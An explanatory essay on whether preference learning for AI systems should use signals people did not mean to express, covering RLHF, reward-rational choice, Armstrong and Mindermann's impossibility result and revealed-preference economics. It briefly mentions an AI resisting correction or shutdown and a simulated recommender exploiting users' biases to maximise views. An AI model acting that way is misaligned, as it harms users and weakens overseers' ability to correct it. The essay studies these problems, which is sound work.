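# Should preference learning use signals people chose not to express?

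## Signals people give without meaning to, and signals they take back

Preference learning means inferring what people want from data about them, so that a system can act on it. Search engines and recommender systems have done this for decades, mostly with clicks. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, the best-known use has been training chatbots. People compare answers, and developers adjust the chatbot towards the ones people liked.

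Users produce many signals besides the judgements developers ask them for. They pause, scroll, delete half-written sentences, and ask for things they later ask to have removed. Software can record nearly all of this. People disagree about whether developers should learn from it, and they often confuse how informative the behaviour is with whether anyone is entitled to use it.

### Learning from comparisons

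The standard method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an output. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model towards high scores. This last step uses the reward model's predictions in place of people's own judgments, so any mistake in the reward model about what people wanted is passed on to the chatbot.

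A typical data point is a prompt, two answers, and a note of which answer somebody preferred. Developers usually turn such notes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a number r, its reward, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A) − r(B)

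If two answers have equal rewards, the probability of a person choosing either one is one half. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability of choosing it is about 73%; a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so a reward of 4 has no meaning on its own. During training, the penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the person made. If the model scored the chosen answer 2 higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.13; if it scored it 2 lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Developers adjust the model to minimize the average penalty.

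*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists know this formula as the binary logit model of choice. It adds that the reward model approximates people's preferences and that nobody observes a "true" reward behind them. Using the formula doesn't require believing that human values are a single number. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of the answer the person judging it was using. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity among the conditions that person works under, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

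A single A-or-B label also doesn't show how close the choice was, though the formula can represent a close call as a small gap. Lambert reports that some early RLHF projects asked people to place their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the result to A or B for training.

The formula works with any behaviour that someone can read as ranking one output above another, even if the person never agreed to compare two answers. Developers have good reasons to look for such behaviour. Lambert puts the cost of a serious collection effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Ordinary users rarely volunteer feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of them ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some who try to give feedback get stuck. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described knowing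 what they wanted but being unable to phrase it so that the model understood, and a few said that people give up within 15 or 20 minutes on a task that isn't working.

### A resignation letter

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a resignation letter. She types that her manager is a bully, then deletes the line before sending. The chatbot offers two drafts, and she lingers over the blunt one but picks the mild one. Then she asks it to mention her illness, and a minute later tells it to leave that out.

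Her request for a letter and her choice of the mild draft are expressed signals, because she made both openly for the chatbot to act on. Her lingering is a by-product signal, behaviour that accompanies an action and that she did not mean as a message. The line about her manager is a withheld signal, which she wrote but did not send. The request about her illness is a retracted signal, which she expressed and then took back.

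The boundaries between these categories are slightly blurred. If she had sent the line about her manager and then edited it out, it would count as retracted, though her reasons might have been the same. The distinction still matters in practice. The chatbot can read the request about her illness in the conversation. To get the deleted line, somebody has to build software that monitors the text box before she presses send, much as researchers at Facebook once studied posts that people typed and never published.

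Her withdrawal is an expressed signal, and it clearly means that her illness should be left out of the letter. It is unclear how much her earlier request still shows about what she wants. She may no longer want the illness mentioned, or she may still want it mentioned but be afraid of what her manager will do with the information.

### Meaning something and telling someone

Paul Grice's distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning, from *Meaning* (1957), can be used to sort these cases. Spots mean measles naturally, as smoke means fire in the example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean nonnaturally that the bus is full. The spots can't have meant measles if the patient had no measles, but the rings could still have meant that the bus was full even if the conductor was mistaken and it wasn't.

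Grice used examples to work out what the second kind requires. On his account, to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. If he leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner, he has told the detective nothing, because he intends the detective never to notice his purpose. Nor does Grice count it as telling when a child who feels faint openly lets its mother see how pale it is, because the pallor is evidence whatever the child intends. A spontaneous frown is likewise a natural sign of displeasure, while a frown put on to convey displeasure has the same effect only if the onlooker takes it as meant. The sociologist Erving Goffman drew a similar line between the expression a person "gives" and the expression a person "gives off", in a passage reproduced in New Learning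 Online's *Goffman on the Presentation of Self*.

The woman's lingering is like the spontaneous frown in that any meaning it has is natural. By Grice's test with the measles, a pause that naturally means doubt cannot be a lie, which is a large part of the appeal of such signals. But somebody first has to establish that this pause did mean doubt, since she may have been answering the door.

The deleted line is harder to classify. Its words give it content that a pause lacks, but in the end she didn't intend anyone to read it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a standard objection to Grice, that people seem to mean something when they write in a diary or practise a speech in an empty room. If that is right, the woman may well have meant that her manager is a bully, even though she told no one. Or she may have typed the sentence to see whether she believed it, and found she didn't.

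Her request about the illness, by contrast, fully passes Grice's test, because she told the chatbot that she was ill and what she wanted done about it. Withdrawing the request does not change the fact that she told it.

### Who the message was for

Grice defined telling somebody something partly in terms of the audience. Research on chatbots mostly leaves the audience out and divides feedback into explicit and implicit, with little agreement on the boundary between them. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 300 real chatbot conversations by hand and found 101 pieces of unsolicited feedback in 77 of them. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased a request; only 9 were praise. They call this "explicit feedback" because the judgement is in the words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025)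 use the same categories but call such messages "implicit feedback". Their opening example is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" In the conversations they annotated in full, such messages made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns.

Either label is defensible. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) repeats an older definition from information retrieval, under which feedback is implicit when people are getting on with their own task and may not know that anyone is using their behaviour as a judgement. The person with the plot wants a labelled axis, so the message is implicit under that definition. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the division by whether a person gives the feedback deliberately, but its formal test counts feedback as implicit if the system needs a further model to turn it into a usable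 score. That test classes the sentence "I was not satisfied with the behavior", spoken to a household robot, as implicit, along with gestures and physiological signals, even though it is clearly deliberate.

It is probably least confusing to define explicit feedback as a judgement that a person gives on purpose to rate an output, such as a thumbs-up, and implicit feedback as anything else a person does that somebody reads as a judgement of the output. Much implicit feedback in this sense is plain speech addressed to someone else. When the woman writes "leave out the illness", she wants the chatbot to change the letter. She is not trying to get engineers at the company to believe anything. Grice held that only a speaker's primary intention bears on what an utterance means, and not the further effects the speaker hopes for. An effect she never considered is even less relevant to the meaning.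 A thumbs-up is different because it has little point unless it reaches whoever runs the service.

Users could know that their chats go into training, but their knowledge is patchy. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some offered no way to do so. The policies often lacked essential information, and consumers rarely read such documents. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study in which many participants had mistaken expectations about opting out of training and about what deleting their data would do. Even users who fully understood how their chats were used would not be talking to the developer, just as someone who knows that a colleague can overhear a phone call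 is not talking to the colleague. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues think users may come to expect models to use natural feedback, and a user who corrected a chatbot to improve the next version would be talking to its makers.

### Prediction, welfare and permission

Suppose the developer has the complete record of the woman's session. Does it predict what she will do, such as which draft she would pick tomorrow? Does it show what she wants, or what would be good for her? And may the developer use it?

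Anyone can check a prediction by waiting, but there is no such check on what is good for her. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six possible targets for aligning an AI system. These targets show how far a prediction can differ from what is good for her. The right-hand column applies them to the letter.

| Target | The system does what… | For the letter, this might mean |
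|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | the mild draft, without the word "illness" |
| Expressed intentions | she means it to do | also dropping any hint from which a reader could guess the illness |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | the mild draft if the choice counts, perhaps a blunter one if the lingering does |
| Informed preferences | she would want if rational and informed | mentioning the illness after all, if that would gain her something she doesn't know about |
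| Interests | is objectively best for her | suggesting that she wait a week before resigning |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | being fair to the manager as well |

Predicting what people will choose means learning their revealed preferences, the target that economists have studied most. Gabriel grants that this target has advantages, such as relying on data a system can get, but the objections are serious. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone might pick the mild draft, for example, because she wants peace, wants a good reference, or is afraid. People also prefer things that harm them, and some of their preferences concern how others should live. Preferences adapt to circumstances, and Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how a person who has known mostly misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than others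 are. A woman who has spent years under a bullying manager may have learned to ask for very little. Her choice of the mild draft would then predict her next choice very well but be a poor guide to her welfare.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks, which need not benefit the person clicking or reflect their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a milder conclusion. People construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for these, though not as the target of alignment. On that view, a pause or a deleted line might still be useful as evidence of a preference, and so as indirect evidence of the values, norms and reasons behind it.

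The targets in the lower rows of the table have problems too. To work out the woman's informed preferences, someone has to apply a corrective filter to what she actually did, and even fully informed people can have self-destructive or malicious aims. Gabriel is more favourable to objective interests, since most people accept some core elements of well-being, but he points out that something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it, as with stealing. He favours principles that combine several of the targets and are chosen by a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

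Of the six targets, only values covers permission. A later definition by Gabriel and others, cited in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), comes closer. Under that definition, an aligned system helps its user at the user's request and in the manner the user expects. A chatbot that sharpened the woman's letter because of a line she had deleted would therefore fail her, even if the sharper letter were better. Permission also doesn't make a signal accurate. The participants in the study by Chang and colleagues agreed to have their mouse movements and gaze recorded, but the researchers still had to find out whether the recordings were any guide to what the participants preferred.

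## The view that all behaviour is evidence of what people want

Some AI researchers hold that a helpful system should learn from everything people do, whether or not they meant it as a message. On this view, the woman's lingering and her deleted line are evidence about the letter she wants, just as her request is, though they are harder to interpret.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, as the last of three principles for building AI. The first is that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as it can, the second is that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and the third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

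Russell starts from the difficulty of stating an objective completely and correctly. A machine that pursues a flawed objective does damage, and a capable one has reason to resist correction. Uncertainty about the objective changes this, provided the machine can learn more. Russell points out that averaging over the objectives people might have, and maximising that average, is valid only if no further evidence can arrive. People keep providing evidence by acting, so a machine that ignores it will serve them worse than it could.

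The principle treats behaviour as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. Russell criticises social media algorithms that maximise clicks, because they learn to make users' clicking more predictable. A system built on the three principles would instead use someone's clicks to work out what they want, and might conclude that they would have preferred to go to bed.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats physical corrections, comparisons, orders and even the reward function a designer tries to write down as behaviour. The view counts speaking as behaviour too, so it does not contrast what people say with what they do.

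Russell and others make the idea precise with assistance games. In the simplest one, a robot's job is to maximise payoffs that only a human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each set of payoffs the human might have and updates these probabilities as the two interact. Under certain assumptions about the starting probabilities, Russell reports, the robot's presence never makes the human worse off on average. The robot also never gains by preventing the human from switching it off. The human may act differently because the robot is there, perhaps to teach it something. For example, a woman who knew that a chatbot read her deletions might start deleting things so that it would see them.

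### Behaviour as a noisy choice

A system can learn from a shove or a silence only if it has a rule linking that behaviour to what the person wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a single method for interpreting all such behaviour. They observe that people constantly "leak" information about their preferences. For example, shoes in a neat row by the door show that somebody took the trouble to line them up.

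The recipe begins with a set of options. The system treats whatever the person did as a choice from this set, even if nobody ever showed her the options. For example, if she switches off a robot, her options were pressing the switch and leaving it alone.

The next step is a "grounding function", which translates each option into something the robot does. The robot needs this because its reward function, which scores how good an outcome is for the person, applies to the robot's conduct, not to button presses. Pressing the switch translates into what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone translates into whatever the robot was about to do. A person who presses the switch has ranked standing still above the robot's plan, and the recipe treats leaving it alone as the opposite ranking.

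The third step allows for mistakes. People choose better options more often, but don't always choose the best one. If r(c) is the reward of the outcome that option c leads to, the probability of choosing c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set

β (beta) measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula describes someone who settles for choices that are good enough on average, with a lower β for someone who settles for less. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for chatbots.

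Finally, the system applies Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the observed choice more likely. Suppose the chatbot starts with two equally probable hypotheses, that the mild draft is worth 1 more to the woman than the blunt one, or that it is worth 1 less. She picks the mild draft. At β = 1, the probability of that choice was 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the probability that she prefers the mild draft rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The same choice would raise it to 0.95 at β = 3, but only to 0.52 at β = 0.1.

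The click is the same in these cases, so the difference comes entirely from how rational the engineers assumed she was. At β = 1, the chatbot would need three independent choices in the same direction to reach the 0.95 that a single choice gives at β = 3.

The same arithmetic shows how much accuracy a chatbot can lose by ignoring evidence. Suppose the chatbot is 60% confident that the mild draft would suit her better, and it can also detect which draft she lingers over. If lingering picks out the better draft 73% of the time, a chatbot that follows it offers the right draft 73% of the time, compared with 60% for one that ignores it. But suppose her lingering is unrelated to what she wants and falls equally often on either draft. A chatbot that still treats it as 73% reliable will be right only half the time, and she would have been better off if it had ignored her lingering. Jeon and colleagues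 accept that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### The options she passed over

Interpreting a deletion requires guessing what the person's options were, whereas in a comparison between two drafts they are visible. Suppose the woman deletes the line calling her manager a bully, and the chatbot is estimating whether the letter should contain the accusation. Again assume two equally likely hypotheses, a reward difference of 1, and β = 1.

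If her options were to send the line or delete it, deleting it gives a probability of 0.73 that she wants the accusation left out. But she also chose to type the line when she could have typed nothing, and that choice gives a probability of 0.73 that she wants it included. If the chatbot counts both choices, they cancel out and the probability returns to one half. Or perhaps she was only deciding what to tell a chatbot and the letter would have been the same either way, in which case the deletion is no evidence of what she wants in the letter. The keystrokes are the same under all of these readings, so an engineer has to choose one before the formula can produce a probability.

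Pauses are even harder to interpret, because the alternative to a three-second pause might be a two-second pause or an immediate click. It also isn't obvious which letter a three-second pause should translate into. One answer, from models of response time, is that people take longer over close choices, but this is also an assumption about the person.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a guessed set of options may be wrong and lead to worse inferences. Some of their own examples show how easily this happens. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. It should infer that the speaker doesn't want this, because someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. And when people press a button to punish a robot, experiments suggest that they compare its behaviour with what they expected, so one person may reward what another punishes. Jeon and colleagues also suggest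 learning from the type of feedback a person picks. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has passed up the chance to correct it or talk to it. That is reasonable, but the list of things a person didn't do has no natural end.

Inferences from what people leave undone also depend on what they had the chance to do. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm that uses the state of a room to infer what people want, without seeing anyone act in it. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the unbroken vase on the way. For each reward function Alice might have, the algorithm simulates how she would have moved around beforehand and how likely she was to leave the vase intact. An intact vase is more likely if she cares about vases, so the robot goes around it.

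This worked in several small simulated worlds. The algorithm received no instructions, but it inferred that Alice wanted apples picked because two were already in a basket. It also inferred that she wanted a toy train kept running, because the train was running and a battery was missing. Two rival methods only penalised the robot for changing its surroundings, so it left the vase intact but picked no apples.

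The algorithm went wrong when Alice had no opportunity to act differently. In one room, the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so its being unbroken was no evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the researchers left Alice's starting point uncertain, the algorithm considered routes on which she would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it. The results also depended on how long the algorithm assumed Alice had been in the room. If it assumed 100 steps, an unbroken vase was stronger evidence that she cared about it, but finding only two apples began to suggest that she wasn't interested in apples. Similarly, a user who never complains about a chatbot's tone may like it, or she may never have read an answer to the end.

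Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic because they gave the algorithm the rules of each world and a list of the features that might matter. They also doubt that a robot should always do the tasks it infers, because it may do those instead of what a person asked for.

### Pizzas, faces and screens

Researchers can test this kind of inference properly when they already know what people want. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pass ingredients to people making pizzas. The robot had to learn each person's preference about the order of the ingredients or how many could be on the table at once. People could press buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot did. The robot also applied the formula above to how they made their pizzas, so if someone put cheese on before sauce, it inferred that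 they preferred that order.

In simulation, combining button presses with actions gave an average error in the estimated preferences of 0.15 after ten pizzas, compared with 0.25 for button presses alone and 0.24 for actions alone. But the simulated people chose their actions by the same formula that the robot used to interpret them. When the researchers gave the robot a wrong value of β for the person's actions, its error usually rose.

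The results with 21 real people, who made three pizzas each, were weaker. The error was 0.85 with both sources, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone, but the overall difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The robot would have acted against the person's preferences 33% of the time with actions alone, 36% with both sources and 47% with buttons alone. So people's ordinary work probably contained useful information about their preferences, perhaps more than the buttons did, but the study was too small to establish that combining the two sources helps.

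An earlier project learned from examples what a reaction means, which avoided guessing at options. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car, and the viewers' pay depended on its score. The researchers told the viewers that they were recording their reactions for research, but not how they would use them. Since the researchers knew the score of every event, they could train a neural network to predict the score from facial expressions and head movements.

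The network ranked the three kinds of event better than chance on recordings it hadn't seen. In live sessions with ten new viewers, an agent that learned from their faces beat a random policy in nine. Using recordings of people watching a robot sort cans for recycling, the network also ranked the robot's attempts better than chance once the researchers pooled the viewers' reactions. Six of the authors tried to rank the original events from the videos, and only one did clearly better than chance.

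These viewers had nothing else to look at, and money gave them all the same goal. Outside the laboratory, a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, as Cui and colleagues note, and a person may be smiling at something else. They also warn that others could use such a system without people's consent, for instance to read reactions to political messages.

More recent systems use language models to interpret much longer records. For *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded people's computer screens for at least four days. A language model described what each person did, then grouped the descriptions into "insights" about why, first within each day and then across days. One insight was that a participant's use of productivity tools signalled an intention to work but was often a reaction to tasks that had already piled up.

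Nine participants rated these insights and the more factual statements of an earlier system on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, and the factual statements scored −0.37. For accuracy, the insights scored 1.30 and the statements 1.72, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test with 12 people, the researchers used the insights to steer an AI assistant. Participants thought its suggestions addressed their underlying needs better than those of an assistant that had information only about the task (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale), but found the two assistants equally useful in the moment.

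The ratings are encouraging but are weaker evidence than a known preference about cheese, because people readily accept general descriptions of their personality as true, and participants did not rate insights about somebody else for comparison. Some insights were also wrong. One participant, whom the system had observed only during spring break, did not recognise herself in several of them.

Another participant read that his time cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed, but not with the system's conclusion that this was bad for him. The system had treated his research as what he wanted and the cooking as a lapse. The same screen recording could equally have come from someone who valued the cooking and had let work take over too much of his life.

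### Someone who always does the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy π, which lists what she would do in every situation:

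p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn π, and has to work out both p and R from it. Now take a planner that always does the reverse of what p would do. Given any reward function, it acts as p would act on the negative of that function. Call it −p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If this planner has the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

So a rational woman who wants a quiet exit behaves exactly like an anti-rational woman who wants a confrontation and reliably defeats her own purpose. The formula with β has the same symmetry because it depends only on β multiplied by the reward. An engineer who assumed β = −1 would infer from her choice of the mild draft, with probability 0.73, that she preferred the blunt one.

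More data can't help the observer tell the two women apart, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly. Recording their gaze, pauses and deleted drafts would make no difference, because both women would look, pause and delete in the same way. They would also make the same requests, so the anti-rational one would ask for what she does not want. The result therefore gives no reason to trust expressed signals and reject unexpressed ones. Interpreting either kind requires an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their wants, but the assumption that people usually ask for what they want is much easier to accept than any particular theory of what pauses mean.

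Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't rule out the anti-rational woman, however ridiculous she seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, such as a woman who wants nothing and whose planner is merely a list of her actions. A realistic account would have to be much longer because it would have to describe every human bias in detail, including, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point informally and state it as a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

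Behaviour still narrows down the reward function once someone fixes the planner, as the woman's click did at β = 1. But the planner has to come from something other than behaviour, so Russell's principle is false if it means that behaviour alone is enough. His framework doesn't depend on that reading, because assistance games already include some model of how the human acts, and researchers have extended them to imperfectly rational people.

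### What to assume about people

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which nobody could deduce from observation alone. People must already make such assumptions, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. The taxi experiment relied on the assumption that its viewers wanted more money.

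Such assumptions work well where nearly everyone shares them. Where people disagree, someone has to decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The man who cooked with his friends also disagreed with a language model about his own case.

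Another reply is to model the biases that psychologists have documented. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 for short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, inferring people's biases and preferences at the same time, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly afterwards. In a common version, a reward worth v after a delay of d days feels like v / (1 + d). A person with this bias who is offered 6 today or 10 tomorrow compares 6 with 5 and takes the 6. Ten days in advance, she compares about 0.55 with 0.83 and plans to wait for the 10. Under the noisy-choice formula, her repeated choices of the 6 can be explained only as a preference for it or as a long run of errors. With a model that includes the bias, we can infer that she valued the 10 more all along.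 The economists Rubinstein and Salant similarly infer preferences from a model of how choices become distorted.

This is an improvement where the bias is well understood. The theorem still applies, though, because somebody had to decide that her impatience was a bias rather than what she wanted.

Gorman and Armstrong object to this approach for a different reason. A system that learns people's biases to correct for them can also exploit them. They simulated a website that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video had five features, such as genre and storyline, that matched the user's preferences to some degree, and five others, such as cliff-hangers, that exploited the user's irrationalities. If D is the distance between the first five features and the user's preferences, and E is the distance between the other five and the user's irrationalities, the user watches to the end with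 probability exp(−D² − E²). The value the user gets from the video is 10 − 100D², where zero means that doing something else would have been just as good.

Suppose one video is close to the user's taste but has few tricks that work on them (D² = 0.05, E² = 0.8). They finish it 43% of the time and get a value of 5. Another video is further from their taste but full of tricks that work on them (D² = 0.15, E² = 0.1). They finish it 78% of the time and get a value of −5. A system that optimises for completed views will recommend the second video.

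Across 150 simulated users, a system that had full information about them and tried to maximise completed views got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them with an average value of −2.4. A system that chose the video closest to their preferences got them to finish only about 46%, but gave them a value of about +3. Among the systems that maximised views, the one that started out knowing only the users' preferences did the least harm, though it became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

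Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, concludes that systems should learn preferences labelled as preferences, and not biases labelled as biases. This is sensible advice for a system whose owner profits from attention. It is less clearly right for one that aims to help, because that system might need to recognise someone's late-night impatience to avoid acting on it.

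Either way, somebody has to label which behaviour reflects a preference. In the simulation, the researchers decided in advance that a good storyline was a preference and a cliff-hanger was a trick. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that they could not have learned this from any viewing record. Gorman and Armstrong accept this, and say that learning human values will require at least some labelled examples. In the case of the letter, the woman is the obvious person to say whether lingering over the blunt draft reflected a preference or a passing temptation, so somebody would have to ask her.

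## The view that only consistent choices count

Many economists are wary of asking people what they want or guessing at their psychology, and would rather look at what people choose. But people often choose differently when little seems to have changed. One response is to treat a choice as evidence of what someone wants only if she makes it consistently. On this view, the woman's choice of the mild draft is evidence if she would also have made it the next morning, or with the two drafts in the opposite order. Her lingering over the blunt draft is not evidence by itself, because it was not a choice.

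The economist Paul Samuelson laid the groundwork in 1938, when he proposed basing the theory of consumers on what they buy rather than on the satisfaction they get from it. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person because it fits her choices. This works only if her choices are consistent. Under Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks the mild draft when the blunt one is available never picks the blunt one when the mild one is available. If a third draft is added, she may pick that instead, but she can't switch from the mild one to the blunt one.

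When choices satisfy the axiom, an observer can infer a ranking of the options directly from them. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, writes that some economists take this ranking to reveal a person's objectives, and hold that she is better off the more fully she achieves them. Bernheim prefers to define welfare by the choices themselves. On his view, policymakers should defer to choices, perhaps because choices are good proxies for well-being, because deference leads to better government, or because a person's choice deserves respect. He also notes that satisfying the axiom doesn't prove that someone has coherent objectives, since a person who mechanically works through a checklist can satisfy it too.

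Relying on choices alone has drawbacks. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that Samuelson took his test for whether a concept was meaningful from logical positivism, and that this test left economists with no accepted way to talk about information on people's utility that is richer than their choices. Pauses and deleted drafts would be such information. Beck argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that recent philosophical defences of the theory also fail. Still, many economists hesitate to judge welfare by anything other than choice, mostly because they trust the alternatives less.

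### When the default changes the choice

A more practical problem is that people's choices depend on frames. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that changes what people choose but not what the options are worth to them. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for targeted advertising. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out. Customers can allow or refuse it under both policies, but if similar customers face each policy, at least a quarter would decide differently under the other one. If those customers' preferences about their data don't depend on the policy, their choices can't reveal those preferences under both.

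Not every change in circumstances is a frame. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't being inconsistent, because the season changes how much she enjoys each. Whether a feature counts as a frame depends on what matters to the person. An observer has to judge that before inferring her preferences from her choices.

### Choices that she never reverses

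Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, respond by keeping the parts of people's choices that do hold together. They describe every choice by the set of options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that somebody choosing on the person's behalf should disregard. Examples are the order of the options, the default, and the time of day. They then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation:

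x P* y if, in every situation where x and y are both available, she never chooses y

She unambiguously chooses x over y. She doesn't have to choose x every time, since she may sometimes prefer a third option to both.

Bernheim and Rangel decide what belongs in the ancillary condition by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. "Chosen by the buyer at noon" is no longer true if the planner chooses, so it belongs in the ancillary condition. If economists included such conditions in the description of the options, none of the buyer's own choices could guide someone choosing for her.

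The relation can never run in a circle. Suppose the woman unambiguously chose a mild draft over a blunt one, the blunt one over a formal one, and the formal one over the mild one. If she were shown all three, she couldn't pick any of them, because the draft she chose over it would always be available too. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every set of options, so the circle is impossible. If circles were possible, a system that kept replacing her draft with a better one might never stop.

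The proof also assumes that the evidence covers every finite set of options, but comparison data for chatbots usually cover only pairs. When she sees two drafts at a time, she might well pick mild over blunt, blunt over formal, and formal over mild. If she picks the mild draft when she sees all three, the cycle disappears, because she no longer unambiguously chooses the formal draft over the mild one. A developer who never shows all three drafts together would have to predict which one she would pick.

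Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can draw more distinctions than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. But their relation often leaves options unranked. Suppose a news app user picks a long article over a short clip at noon, then picks the clip over the article at midnight. If the hour is an ancillary condition, the relation ranks neither above the other. The app could still conclude that both are better for her than an advertisement she never picks when they are available.

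One could object that the clip is worth more to her when she is tired, just as hot chocolate is worth more in winter. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger this way, as a state that changes the value of the options. If midnight simply means tiredness, the same clicks that seemed inconsistent also fit a consistent preference for articles when she is fresh and clips when she is tired.

The conflict is harder to explain away if she saves the article at noon to read in bed, then picks the clip at midnight instead. Some people would trust her noon choice because she made it in advance, away from temptation. Others would trust her midnight choice because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this. Asking her at noon which of the two choices should prevail would only produce another choice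 made in advance, and they see no reason why a choice about choices should be decisive.

A blog post published by the LSE argues that many basic desires are vague and that there may be several permissible ways of trading them off. The user may care about being informed and about being amused, with no fact about which she cares about more. If so, an app that left the article and the clip unranked would represent her preferences correctly.

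A more serious weakness with large amounts of data is that new choices can remove rankings but never restore them. Suppose a user picks the better of two options 95% of the time and slips at random otherwise. The probability that she never slips in 100 choices is less than 1%, so the relation will almost certainly fail to rank two options that a noisy-choice model would rank with great confidence. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion approaches the standard one as departures from standard choice become small. Their result covers people who always choose something close to what a standard chooser would, but not people who occasionally choose something far from it. They also consider ignoring isolated anomalies, but concede that any behaviour looks coherent if the observer narrows the scope enough. The user's choices, for example, are coherent if noon and midnight are considered separately.

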